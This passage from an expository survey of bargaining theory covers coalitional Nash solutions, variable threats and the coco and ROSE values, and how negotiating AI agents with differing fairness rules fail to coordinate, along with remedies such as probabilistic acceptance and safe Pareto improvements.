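| 48 | (20, 20, 20) | (24, 24, 12) | (28, 28, 4) |

Equal shares give A and B a combined 40. An alternative worth 30 would leave them worse off, so it doesn't change their shares under the coalitional Nash solution. If the alternative is worth 48, the solution gives them exactly 48. Under the Shapley value, either alternative increases their combined share.

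Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, extend Nash bargaining to settings where one coalition's actions affect the others. As in the Nash rule, they subtract each party's own disagreement payoff before multiplying the gains, but what a coalition could earn by leaving only sets a minimum for its members' total. Each coalition divides its payoff this way while competing with the others. Vohra and Ray apply this approach to cartels, joint research and public goods.

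This solution has a clear advantage over the Nash rule for a designer who wants agreements that no group will abandon, but it yields no outcome when the core is empty.

### When stationary strategies give several answers

Restricting parties to stationary strategies doesn't always produce a single prediction. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) analyses a model in which a randomly drawn party either passes or proposes a coalition and a division. The game ends when every member of a proposed coalition accepts, and outsiders get nothing.

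In one of his examples, three parties are equally likely to propose, δ is 0.9, and a coalition needs at least two members. Parties 2 and 3 earn 1 together, but any coalition that includes party 1 earns only 0.4. Parties 2 and 3 always propose to each other. Party 1 has three possible equilibrium strategies:

- It always passes. Parties 2 and 3 then demand about 0.43 each, which is more than a coalition with party 1 can earn.
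- It never passes. Parties 2 and 3 then demand only about 0.35 each, so party 1 can profitably recruit one of them.
- It passes two thirds of the time. Parties 2 and 3 then demand exactly 0.4, and party 1 gains nothing either way.

Each pattern sustains itself. When party 1 passes, both of the others keep their prospects of a good deal, but when it recruits one, the other gets nothing. So the more often party 1 passes, the more it must offer to recruit either of them, which makes passing more attractive.

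Bargaining can have several equilibria even without delay. In another example, every proposer acts at once and larger coalitions always earn more. A single party earns 1 or 2, any pair earns 2.5, and all three earn 5. Party 1 is impatient, proposes 15 times out of 16 and always invites everyone. Parties 2 and 3 always invite everyone in one equilibrium, always go it alone in another, and do each half the time in a third. The parties' expected payoffs from continued talks are then (1.5, 1.4, 1.4), about (2.2, 0.8, 0.8) and (2, 1, 1) respectively. Evdokimov shows that slightly different numbers also give at least three equilibria.

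Expected payoffs are unique if, in every equilibrium, every party does strictly worse by passing than by proposing, and if the coalitions' earnings satisfy M♮-concavity, which economists call gross substitutes. Under gross substitutes, a proposer who must offer one party more to join has no reason to drop another party that would still join for the same amount. The last example violates this condition because party 2 does best either alone or with both of the others. If party 1 requires too large an offer, party 2 drops party 3 as well.

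The condition on earnings holds when a coalition earns the sum of its members' contributions, and also when its earnings come from assigning its members to the posts that suit them best. The proposers may differ in patience and in their chances of proposing. For three parties under majority rule, the absence of delay is enough without the condition on earnings.

When Evdokimov's conditions hold, a party that becomes more productive in every coalition it could join expects a strictly higher payoff, and a party that becomes more patient never expects a lower one. But the gross substitutes condition excludes many games in which members complement each other, including most convex games. For these games, Evdokimov cites an earlier result by Yan, which requires equal patience and equal chances of proposing, and compares only equilibria in which every proposer would lose by adding another member.

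## Threats and the fallback they create

So far the payoffs from failed talks have been fixed, but parties can often change them. A party can prepare to damage the others if they refuse a deal. Under any rule that measures gains from the disagreement point, this preparation can get the party a better deal even if it never does the damage.

Suppose the shared machine needs all three passwords, payments are impossible, and B again has an old machine worth 12 to it if talks fail. The Nash rule gives (12, 18, 4). Now A commits to disabling B's old machine if there is no agreement. B's fallback drops to 0, and the Nash payoffs become (20, 10, 6⅔). A gains 8 and B loses 8, even though A never carries out the threat. C gains 2⅔ without threatening anyone, so a bystander may have reason to welcome a threat. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same payoffs as the Nash rule in both cases. Under the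 equal-gains rule, the threat changes the payoffs from (6, 18, 6) to (10, 10, 10).

The threat depends on commitment, because A gains nothing by disabling the machine once talks have failed. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, quote John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1972 distinction between fixed and variable threats. Threats are fixed if the situation determines what happens without a deal, and variable if each party can choose how to retaliate and bind itself to that choice.

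### Threats chosen in advance

Nash analysed variable threats in 1953. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, describe his scheme for two parties who can pay each other. Each party first declares what it will do if talks fail, and these two strategies produce a disagreement point (d1, d2). The parties then choose the actions with the largest total payoff, s, and share the gain over the disagreement point equally. Party 1 ends up with

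½s + ½(d1 − d2),

and party 2 with ½s − ½(d1 − d2). Only the difference between the fallbacks matters, so a threat helps a party if it would cost the other side more than itself. One party wants the difference to be as large as possible and the other wants it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum contest, and by John von Neumann's minmax theorem it has a definite value when both sides play it well.

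Suppose Alice can do nothing except pay Bob, who chooses one of three actions.

| Bob's action | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Selfish | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Harm | −20 | 3 | −23 |

The largest total payoff is 10, so Bob works in any efficient deal. If the harmful action is unavailable, his best threat is the selfish one, and Alice pays him 7 for his work, leaving her with 5 − 2 = 3. If harm is available, Bob threatens that instead, and the payoffs become −6.5 for Alice and 16.5 for Bob. Alice now pays 16.5 for work that is worth 10 to her, because she would lose 20 by refusing. Compared with the selfish action, harm takes 20 from Alice and 1 from Bob, so threatening it raises Bob's payoff by half the difference, or 9.5.

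Harsanyi extended this scheme to any number of parties in 1963. For every way of dividing the parties into two camps, each camp chooses the joint strategy it would use against the other. Every coalition promises its members a share of what it can secure, and the members use the Nash rule to divide each gain. A party's final payoff is the sum of its shares from all the coalitions it belongs to. Any member could choose its camp's threat, because members that care only about their own final payoffs would all choose the same kind of threat.

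Harsanyi's scheme also works without payments. It starts from any Pareto optimal agreement and uses the rates at which the parties could trade small amounts of payoff there as prices in an imaginary currency. It then calculates what each party would get if it could pay and be paid in that currency, and converts the results back. The agreement qualifies if this calculation leaves it unchanged. On the three-password machine, the currency is machine time and the calculation divides the period equally, so only equal thirds qualify, as under the Nash rule. The two rules always agree in pure bargaining, where refusal is the only threat. Harsanyi held that several agreements may qualify in other games with three or more parties.

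### The coco value

For two parties who can pay each other, Kalai and Kalai give a shorter route to the same result. If an outcome pays the parties a and b, it can be split into two parts:

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

In the first part the parties' interests are identical, and in the second they are exactly opposed. The cooperative–competitive value, or coco value, adds the best possible result of the first part to the minmax result of the second. For Alice and Bob, the first part yields 5 each. The second moves 2 from Alice to Bob without the harmful action and 11.5 with it. The parties never actually play the second part, which only sets the payment.

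A threat can be a refusal to help rather than an act of harm, as in one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, where the first party can give up 1 so that the second gains 3. The coco value is (1, 1), so the second party pays the first 2. Kalai and Kalai point out that several older solutions with variable threats, including those of Nash, Raiffa and Selten, give the coco value when two fully informed parties can pay each other.

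The coco value is also the only two-party rule that satisfies five axioms:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the largest available total.
- Shift invariance: a fixed bonus for one party raises that party's payoff by the same amount and leaves the other's unchanged.
- Payoff dominance: a party whose payoff is higher than the other's in every outcome does not end up with less.
- Invariance to redundant strategies: a new action changes nothing if the party could already imitate it by randomising among its old ones.
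- Monotonicity in actions: a party never loses by gaining an action.

Shiran Rachmilevitch's *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) applies the idea to bargaining problems by splitting bargaining solutions into analogous parts. The Nash rule is the only scale-invariant rule that satisfies an axiom suggested by this split. The Nash rule and the coco value therefore share a foundation, so someone who dislikes how the coco value treats threats has some reason to re-examine how the Nash rule uses the disagreement point.

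### Threat power among three or more parties

Kohlberg and Neyman give a simple formula for Harsanyi's value when parties can pay each other. It treats a coalition S and everyone outside it as two players. The threat power of S, δ(S), is the largest amount by which S can guarantee that its total payoff exceeds the outsiders' total. For the grand coalition N, δ(N) is the largest total payoff the parties can achieve. To find a party's value, the formula averages δ(S) over all coalitions of each size that include the party, then averages the results over all sizes from 1 to n.

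The example can be extended by adding Carol, who is in the same position as Alice. If Bob works, Alice and Carol get 10 each and he gets 0. If he is selfish, they get 0 each and he gets 4. If he does harm, they get −20 each and he gets 3. Bob's threat power is 3 + 40 = 43 when he acts alone. Bob and either of the others have a joint threat power of 4, and all three together have 20. Bob's value is therefore (43 + 4 + 20)/3 = 22⅓, which leaves −1⅙ each for Alice and Carol. Without the harmful action, Bob's value would be 9⅓ and theirs would be 5⅓ each.

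Doubling the damage from 20 to 40 raises Bob's reward for threatening it only from 9.5 to 13. The harmful action would hurt Carol as much as Alice, so if Bob and Carol sided against Alice, they would do better with the selfish action.

On the two-password machine with payments, the formula gives (30, 15, 15), the same as the Shapley value. An agent in this example can withhold its password but do no further damage.

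Kohlberg and Neyman prove that only this value satisfies five axioms. Four are versions of the axioms for the Shapley value: efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom. The fifth, balanced threats, is new and requires every party's value to be zero if every coalition, including the grand coalition, has a threat power of zero. The axioms imply that every party gets at least what it can guarantee itself.

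The proof first shows that a game's values depend only on its coalitions' threat powers. Suppose two games give every coalition the same threat power. If we add to each a third game that cancels those powers, everyone's value is zero in both sums by balanced threats, so by additivity the first two games have the same values. The proof then builds every possible list of threat powers from two kinds of simple game. In one, each member of a group gets 1 if they all consent. In the other, each member must name at least one member of the group, and members lose 1 each time someone names them. The axioms determine the values in both kinds, and additivity extends them to every game.

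Without the balanced threats axiom, an older method also satisfies the remaining axioms. It assigns each coalition the most it can guarantee its own members and then takes the Shapley value. This accounts for a threat's effect on the victim but not on the party making it. In the example with only Alice and Bob, suppose that harming Alice would leave Bob with −10 instead of 3. The coco value then reduces Bob's payoff from 16.5 to 10, while the older method gives him 17 in both cases.

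Kohlberg and Neyman use their value to estimate how much a corrupt official could collect in bribes. An official who decides on each project separately gets half of what the projects are worth. One who must approve all of them or none gets only about a quarter when there are many applicants, because the official cannot block one project without blocking the rest. If two such officials must both approve, their combined share rises to about 42 per cent, but if either one's approval is enough, it falls to about 8 per cent.

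A party can also threaten to withhold information. In another of their examples, one firm can earn 4 if a second firm cooperates and a third reveals which of two technologies the market will favour. The three firms' values are 2, 1 and 1 respectively. If a fourth firm has the same information as the third, those two get only ⅓ each, and the second firm's value rises to 1⅓.

Agents that interact over many rounds also have to decide how to count future threats. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) extends the value in two ways. The first calculates each coalition's threat power over the whole future and then combines the results. The second applies the formula again in each situation, counting what the parties can expect later. The two methods always agree for two parties but can differ for three,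 where the second violates a version of balanced threats. In simulated grid games, the methods usually ranked the players' strength the same way but sometimes gave substantially different payments. Three agents using this value over time would therefore also have to agree on a method.

### Which axiom the extension drops

In *On the difficulty of extending the coco value* (2019), Rachmilevitch proved that the five coco axioms and a mild dummy-player axiom cannot all hold for more than two parties.

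An official with one permit and two applicants shows how such a conflict can arise. The permit is worth 1 to either applicant, and the official's own payoff is always 0. If the official may approve only applicant 1, applicant 2 has no influence and nothing to gain, so it gets 0. The official and applicant 1 get ½ each, as they would if they were alone. If the official may approve either applicant, monotonicity in actions requires that the official still get at least ½. Payoff dominance then requires that each applicant also get at least ½, because neither applicant's payoff is ever below the official's. The three shares would total at least 1½, but only 1 is available.

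Kohlberg and Neyman drop payoff dominance and keep the other four axioms along with their null-player axiom. Their value gives the official ⅔ and each applicant ⅙. They consider payoff dominance unreasonable for more than two parties, and the example supports them. The official is powerful because it can play the applicants off against each other, and comparing its payoffs with theirs does not reveal this.

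Dropping payoff dominance makes the extension possible but does not reduce the reward for threats, which comes from monotonicity in actions. Suppose Bob had no choice but to do harm, and Alice had a switch that changed the outcome to (−6.5, 16.5). She would be wise to use it. If Bob then gains the options of working and being selfish, monotonicity requires that he get at least as much as before, even though harm would now be his own choice.

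The game of chicken gives a reason to reject the axiom. Two drivers head towards each other, and one car has no steering wheel, so the other driver will swerve. If the first car gets a steering wheel, the other driver can demand that they take turns swerving, so the extra option makes the first driver worse off.

### The ROSE value for two parties

The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value gives up monotonicity in actions to achieve threat resistance. Suppose each party is given buttons that destroy some of another party's payoff, and can press them at no loss to itself alongside any other action. Threat resistance requires that adding these buttons not change the outcome.

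A simpler remedy would be to count only fallbacks that a party would really choose. If talks with Alice failed, Bob would be selfish, so the disagreement point would be (0, 4) and an equal split of the gain would give (3, 7). But if harming Alice gave Bob 4.01 instead of 3, he would choose to harm her, and the outcome would jump to about (−7, 17). A tiny change in Bob's payoff from harm, from just below 4 to just above it, would therefore lower Alice's payoff by about 10.

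Curello and Jindani's rule also ignores the harmful action, because it bases each coalition's claim on the option its members like best. But it gives Alice 8 and Bob 2, even though Bob can get 4 without Alice's help.

The ROSE value is (6, 4), with or without the harmful action. Alice pays Bob exactly what he could get by pleasing himself, and he works. When only one party can act, this is the only outcome that satisfies five conditions: Pareto optimality, threat resistance, invariance to redundant actions, a guarantee that each party gets at least what it can secure alone, and monotonicity in actions for the party that acts. The argument has four steps:

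1. Suppose Bob can only work, for (10, 0), or press a button that yields (6, 4). Alice is sure of at least 6 and Bob can secure 4. The total cannot exceed 10, so the outcome must be (6, 4).
2. Let Bob also destroy any amount of either party's payoff. By threat resistance, the outcome stays the same.
3. Add the selfish and harmful actions. Bob could already produce (0, 4) and (−20, 3) by pressing the button and destroying some payoff, so these additions are redundant.
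4. Remove the button and the power to destroy, which leaves Bob's three original actions. Losing options cannot raise his payoff above 4, and he can still secure 4 by being selfish. Pareto optimality then gives Alice 6.

When both parties can act, the rule imagines that one of them moves first. For any action it takes, the first party can pay the other just enough to reply in their joint interest instead of selfishly. The first party then keeps

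(largest total after the reply) − (the other's payoff from its best selfish reply).

Let e1 and e2 be the most that each party could extract in this way by choosing its first move well, and let s be the largest total overall. If party 1 moves first, it gets e1 and party 2 gets the rest of s. If party 2 moves first, party 1 gets s − e2. The ROSE value is the average of the two cases, so party 1 gets

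½s + ½(e1 − e2).

The ROSE value has the same form as the coco value, but the contest is over how much surplus each party can extract. For Alice and Bob, s = 10, e1 = 6 and e2 = 4. A button that destroys a fixed amount of the other party's payoff doesn't help its owner, because it lowers the total and the other party's selfish payoff equally. If Alice had a button that cost Bob 1,000 whatever he did, the coco value would give her hundreds for not pressing it, while the ROSE value would still give her 6.

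### The bomb and the random order

The n-party coco value uses the Shapley formula to combine two-party contests between coalitions. The same method fails for the ROSE value, as a contrived example shows. One party is a bomb in a shared house. It chooses whether to explode, and gets 0 if it does and −1 if it does not. If it explodes, the residents get nothing, and each of them values the house at far more than 1. The obvious agreement is to pay the bomb 1 not to explode.

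The Shapley-based method gives the bomb too little. In a contest between two groups of residents, the group that includes the bomb takes the loss from keeping it from exploding. When the bomb joins a group, that loss moves from the opponents to its new partners, so its added value is −1 unless it joins first or last, when it is 0. With nine residents besides the bomb, its average added value over all joining orders is −0.8. The bomb would reject the agreement because it can guarantee itself 0 by exploding.

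The repair puts the individual parties, not the coalitions, in a random order. Take three parties in the order 1, 2, 3, with payoffs u1, u2 and u3 that depend on all their actions. For any actions of parties 1 and 2, define

- W = (largest u1 + u2 + u3 that party 3's reply can produce) − (party 3's best selfish payoff);
- X = (largest u2 + u3 that party 3's reply can produce) − (party 3's best selfish payoff).

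W is what parties 1 and 2 can extract together, and X is what party 2 could extract if it ignored party 1. Party 1 has to leave party 2 as much as X, so it chooses the action that maximises the highest W minus the highest X that party 2 could then achieve. Party 1 gets this difference, and party 2 gets the rest of the highest possible W. Party 3 gets whatever remains of the largest total. A party's ROSE value is its average payoff over all possible orders.

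In the house, the bomb gets 0 in every order, so the residents together pay it exactly 1. Whenever payments are possible, the random-order value is efficient, symmetric, additive and threat resistant, and it gives every party at least what it can guarantee itself. The table compares it with the coco value in the two examples.

| Parties | Rule | Without harm | With harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | Coco | (3, 7) | (−6.5, 16.5) |
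| Alice, Bob | ROSE | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | n-party coco | (5⅓, 5⅓, 9⅓) | (−1⅙, −1⅙, 22⅓) |
| Alice, Carol, Bob | ROSE | (8, 8, 4) | (8, 8, 4) |

### What the ROSE value leaves unsolved

An agent can still gain from a conditional threat, which lowers the victim's payoff only if the victim takes a particular action. The destructive buttons, by contrast, lower it whatever the victim does. Suppose Bob can only work or be selfish, and Alice finds a way to reduce his payoff from the selfish action to zero. If she moves first, she can now extract 10 instead of 6, and the ROSE value changes from (6, 4) to (8, 2). The result is the same if the selfish action would instead make Bob lose 1,000. Alice therefore has a reason to acquire a conditional threat, but she gains nothing more by making it more severe.

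The rule also gives little to parties whose only contribution is to help others, because no party can get more than its highest payoff in the game without payments. If Bob could only work or do nothing, his payoff would be 0 either way, so the ROSE value would give Alice all 10, while the coco value would give them 5 each. Likewise, a baker with a finished loaf gets almost nothing for it, and even a contract signed before baking covers little more than the cost of the ingredients. The corrupt official also gets nothing under the ROSE value, which seems right. But withholding a permit that a party has a duty to grant produces the same payoffs as withholding labour it is free to refuse, so a rule based on payoffs alone cannot treat the two differently.

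Without payments, the ROSE value requires the same imaginary currency as Harsanyi's model. Several agreements may qualify, even in simple two-party bargaining. The Nash rule equalises the parties' weighted gains, λi(xi − di), where λi is again how much payoff the other party gives up per unit of party i's payoff. An outcome qualifies under the ROSE value if the parties' weighted concessions from the ideal point m, λi(mi − xi), are equal. Suppose the frontier consists of straight lines from (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.5) to (1, 0), and disagreement gives (0, 0). The Nash rule selects (0.7, 0.7), but (0.5, 0.9), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.5) all qualify under the ROSE value, so the parties can still disagree about which to adopt. They could bargain again over that choice, but they would need a new disagreement point.

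In return, making disagreement worse affects the outcome of such problems only if it changes the most a party can demand before the other walks away. Every qualifying outcome is also at least as good for both parties as a coin toss to decide which one gets its best case.

Nobody has proved that a qualifying agreement always exists in general games without payments. The existence proof for rules of this type requires that a party keep a positive share even when its own payoff counts for almost nothing, as long as it can still benefit others. The ROSE value fails this condition because others give such a party only the minimum. Nobody has shown that the n-party version is the only rule with its properties, either.

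### Whether threats should count

One reply to the search for threat-resistant rules is that threat-based values may be correct, and look ugly only because the examples leave out concern for others, morality and law. If Bob cares about Alice, her suffering already lowers his payoff from harming her. On this view, morality and law are agreements that people have reached by bargaining. Imagining every possible threat means imagining that all those agreements have dissolved, and nobody wants to return to that situation.

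The point about empathy has limited force, because harm lowers Alice's payoff by 20 and Bob's by only 1 compared with the selfish action. It therefore remains a useful threat unless Bob minds her loss almost as much as his own. The point about existing agreements is stronger. If a court would reliably punish Bob for harming Alice, he could no longer do so at little loss to himself, and the coco value returns to (3, 7). But here the court removes the threat, and parties with no common authority, or AI agents meeting for the first time, may not have one.

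The merits of the value depend on whether it is used as a forecast or a standard. Kohlberg and Neyman argue that parties in a cooperative process cannot ignore a threat merely because carrying it out would hurt the party that makes it. They estimate bribes to help in designing penalties, which requires an accurate forecast of what threats can earn. If the value is instead built into software agents as a standard, it leads parties to spend resources on acquiring and blocking threats, even if nobody ever carries one out. It gives Bob 9.5 for having the harmful action available, so he would spend up to 9.5 to acquire that action, and Alice would spend as much to stop him.

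## AI agents that hold different ideas of fairness

Designers who disagree about how much threats, best cases or equal gains should matter in a fair bargain may build different rules into their agents. The group can then fail to reach an agreement even if each agent follows a defensible rule.

Suppose the shared machine needs all three passwords and payments are impossible. A and B follow the Nash rule and demand 20 and 10, while C follows the equal-gains rule and demands 10. Meeting these demands would take a third, a third and a half of the period respectively, which adds up to a sixth more than the whole period. If no agent lowers its demand, the machine stands idle and each agent gets 0. B's loss is the most needless, because both rules give it 10 and the dispute is only between A and C.

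The demands clash because A and C each follow the rule that favours them. If A followed the equal-gains rule and C the Nash rule, A would ask for a sixth of the period and C for a third, and a sixth would be left over.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) points out that such a clash can happen even when all sides know each other's payoffs, for instance if one follows the Nash rule and another the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. When a regulation limits A to half the period, A can demand a third under the Nash rule while B and C demand two fifths each under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so the demands again add up to more than the whole period.

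### Normative disagreement in trained agents

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested this problem with learning agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They imagined companies that train negotiating systems separately and then deploy them without consulting each other. They use "normative disagreement" to mean that independently trained agents follow inconsistent welfare functions, which are formulas that score outcomes and so define rules for choosing among them.

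In their simplest example, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless they choose the same. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2.

| Rule | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Bach | (4, 1) |
| Equal gains | Stravinsky | (2, 2) |
| Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky | A fair coin toss | (3, 1½) |

If the payoffs were (3, 2) and (2, 3) instead, the coin toss would be an obvious compromise, compatible with every rule that treats the players alike. Impartiality also excludes some demands in lopsided games. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would rank the second higher, because it has a lower total, a wider gap and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. But in games like the one in the table, impartial rules still select different outcomes.

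Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents in four environments. Two of these, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a grid game in which each agent should leave the other's coins alone, have a single obvious form of cooperation. The other two are a repeated version of the game in the table and a new grid game with two kinds of coin. Both agents must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". Always collecting the cooperation coins gives the largest total payoff but benefits one agent more, so a rule that penalises inequality sometimes lets the other agent take a disagreement coin.

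One training method, learning with opponent-learning awareness, makes each agent account for how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. The other method is a form of tit-for-tat. The agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that minimises its opponent's reward, and it switches to the second when it detects defection. Stastny and colleagues used this method with two welfare functions, the sum of the payoffs and that sum minus a penalty for inequality. The tit-for-tat agents were small neural networks with a memory, trained for 800 episodes of 20 steps in the repeated matrix games and 4,000 episodes of 100 steps in the grid games. Every agent knew its partner's rewards.

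After training, each agent played either with its training partner or with a stranger. A score of 0 meant cooperation had failed, and 1 meant the outcome was the best possible under at least one of the welfare functions. In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, strangers usually cooperated. In the other two games, strangers did slightly worse than training partners if they followed the same welfare function, and much worse if they followed different ones. The table gives the scores of tit-for-tat agents in the new grid game.

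| First agent accepts | Second accepts largest sum | Second accepts inequality penalty | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. This is probably because, as on the shared machine, each agent follows the rule that favours itself in one arrangement and the rule that favours its partner in the other. Some failures also happened because the tit-for-tat agents punished behaviour that served another impartial rule, mistaking it for defection.

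As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose agents that accept both rules, which they call norm-adaptive. Each agent has a set of welfare functions and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to follow a different function, the agent draws again from its set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in the set. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, two such agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

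But flexible agents are easy to exploit. An agent that accepts both rules follows the inequality penalty whenever its partner accepts only that rule, so owners have a reason to deploy stubborn agents. Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can remove this trade-off. Suppose that player 1 follows an equilibrium strategy for reaching (4, 1) and player 2 follows one for reaching (2, 2). Player 1 cannot get more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from the (2, 2) equilibrium. By the same argument, player 2 cannot get more than 1. A strategy that does better than this against strangers is no longer part of an equilibrium, so someone can exploit it.

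The result can also be much worse than (2, 1). If both strategies punish any departure forever, each player ends up with no more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. Baumann therefore recommends proportionate punishments that still allow partial cooperation.

These experiments used two agents and networks that are tiny by current standards. Later tests found the same basic difficulty in language models. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models that could not communicate chose the same option in 47 per cent of games of the Bach or Stravinsky type, about as often as if they had chosen at random. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that models also settle on arbitrary conventions that fail with other agents, so some failures to coordinate involve no dispute about fairness.

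### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way to cooperate with agents that have a different idea of fairness, without rewarding them for that difference. Suppose one agent proposes how to divide 100, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The responder thinks 50 each is fair, but the proposer asks to keep 60. Always accepting would encourage greedier offers, but always refusing would leave both with nothing even when they honestly disagree about what is fair.

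*Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that, under this proposal, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it cannot gain by asking for more than the responder thinks fair. The responder expects about 33, which is better than nothing. If the proposer asks to keep any amount k above 50, the responder accepts with a probability just below 50/k, which is just below 5/8 for a demand of 80.

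The same idea works for a proposer. If a responder insists on $9 out of $10, *ultimatum game* suggests offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder rejects the $1 offers, so it averages $4.50, less than the $5 it would get by accepting equal shares.

Once an agent has received an unfair offer, it gains more by accepting than by refusing. The policy therefore deters greed only if the other side knows in advance that the agent will follow it. Software agents that can inspect each other's code can meet this condition more easily than people can.

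An earlier version of the proposal, Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, has agents accept agreements that are worse for both instead of refusing at random. Suppose two agents get (8, 8) if they fail to cooperate. The first thinks (12, 12) is fair, and the second thinks (11, 13) is. If the first accepted (11, 13), it would reward the second for its opinion. But it can accept (10, 11), because the second then gets less than the 12 it would get under (12, 12). The second can accept too, because the first gets less than the 11 it would get under (11, 13).

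A reply to the post suggests giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves, which is (11, 12) here and better for both. But an agent's own idea of fairness then affects only the other's payoff, so it can claim a larger share, or threaten to, without lowering its own payoff. The acceptance probability has to be slightly below 5/6 so that each extra demand carries a small penalty.

The policy needs a starting idea of a fair outcome, which Yudkowsky deliberately left unspecified. A rule such as the ROSE value could supply one. *ultimatum game* adds that nobody has derived the policy from more basic principles for two sophisticated agents that each try to commit first.

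### Why several opponents are harder

When two agents bargain, a refusal hurts only the refuser and the agent it is meant to deter, but with three agents it also hurts bystanders. Suppose C proposes equal gains, (10, 10, 10), and A thinks C deserves only 6⅔. A should accept with a probability just below ⅔, so that C's expected gain is less than 6⅔. This also reduces B's expected gain from 10 to below 6⅔, although A and C agree that B should get 10.

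If B also follows the Nash rule, A and B each accept with a probability of about ⅔, so both accept only about 4/9 of the time and each agent's expected payoff is about 4.4. To reduce C's expected payoff to 6⅔ and no lower, A and B would each have to accept about 82 per cent of the time, which requires them to coordinate. Each would also prefer that the other refuse, because whichever one refuses gives up 10.

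An offer may also be unfair to one agent and generous to another. If A offers B an extra 2 at C's expense, it is unclear whether B should refuse on C's behalf. The two-party principle allows an agent to accept less than its fair share only if its opponent also gets less. With several opponents, the condition could apply to all of them, any one of them or only the one that made the offer. A reader raised this question in reply to Yudkowsky's post.

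*Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, gives a formal procedure for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, and the procedure picks a Pareto optimal outcome from those in every player's set. Fair sets need not overlap, but the post proves that they do if each player has a response it regards as non-exploitative whatever the others do, and if these responses vary continuously with the others' behaviour.

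In one of its examples, two players would each get 1 by cooperating fully, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it insists that the other's payoff fall below 0.8 by a tenth of its own shortfall. The best outcome that both consider fair gives each player about 0.77, so their self-serving standards make each lose nearly a quarter of what it could have had.

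This generalisation may leave several Pareto optimal outcomes in the overlap, in which case the procedure chooses one arbitrarily. The players would prefer different ones, so they would still have something to bargain over.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach is for the parties to agree on a change that makes every possible outcome of their dispute better for them, without resolving the dispute itself. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced such agreements, called safe Pareto improvements, in 2022. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with a version of the game of chicken in which each of two agents either insists or yields.

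| Choices | Original payoffs | Improved payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| First insists, second yields | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| First yields, second insists | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Both yield | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

The agents could agree to toss a coin over who yields, which would give each an expected 3. But an agent that expects the other to yield anyway expects 5 and would turn this down. Even an agent that does not expect this has a reason to say that it does. A safe improvement avoids the argument because it does not require the agents to agree on what would otherwise have happened. They construct it in three steps:

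1. They set aside any action that a sensible agent would never take. Here the second agent can also concede completely, for payoffs of (8, 0). Yielding is always better for it, so neither agent expects it to concede.
2. They bind themselves to a new game in which each writes down "insist" or "yield". The words do nothing by themselves, but each combination commits the agents to certain actions and payments.
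3. They choose actions and payments that produce the improved payoffs. If the first agent writes "insist" and the second "yield", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, which turns (8, 0) into (5, 3). If both write "insist", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of a real clash and a 7/12 chance that both yield.

Every payoff v in the original game becomes ½v + 2½, so the new game is the old one in different units. For example, in both games, an agent does equally well by insisting or yielding if its opponent insists one time in six.

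The argument assumes that agents ignore any action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and in the units and zero points of the payoffs. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states the second assumption formally. This assumption resembles scale invariance, but applies to how agents compete over an outcome instead of how a rule divides it. The argument also requires that agents can make binding commitments before they play.

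With payments, the method works for any number of agents whenever every outcome they might otherwise reach has a total payoff below the highest possible. The shared machine meets this condition if, by default, A and C would fight over machine time while B asks for its 10 either way. The payoffs to A, B and C are then (0, 0, 0) if A and C both insist, (20, 10, 6⅔) if only A does, (10, 10, 10) if only C does and (10, 10, 6⅔) if neither does. The largest total among these is 36⅔, while running A's job for the whole period earns 60.

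If the agents can commit to payments, they can therefore add 7 to every payoff in all four cases. When A and C both insist, the agents run A's job for just over a third of the period, leave the machine idle for the rest, and share the proceeds, so each gets 7 instead of nothing. Sharing more after a clash, without similarly changing the other outcomes, would make insisting more attractive.

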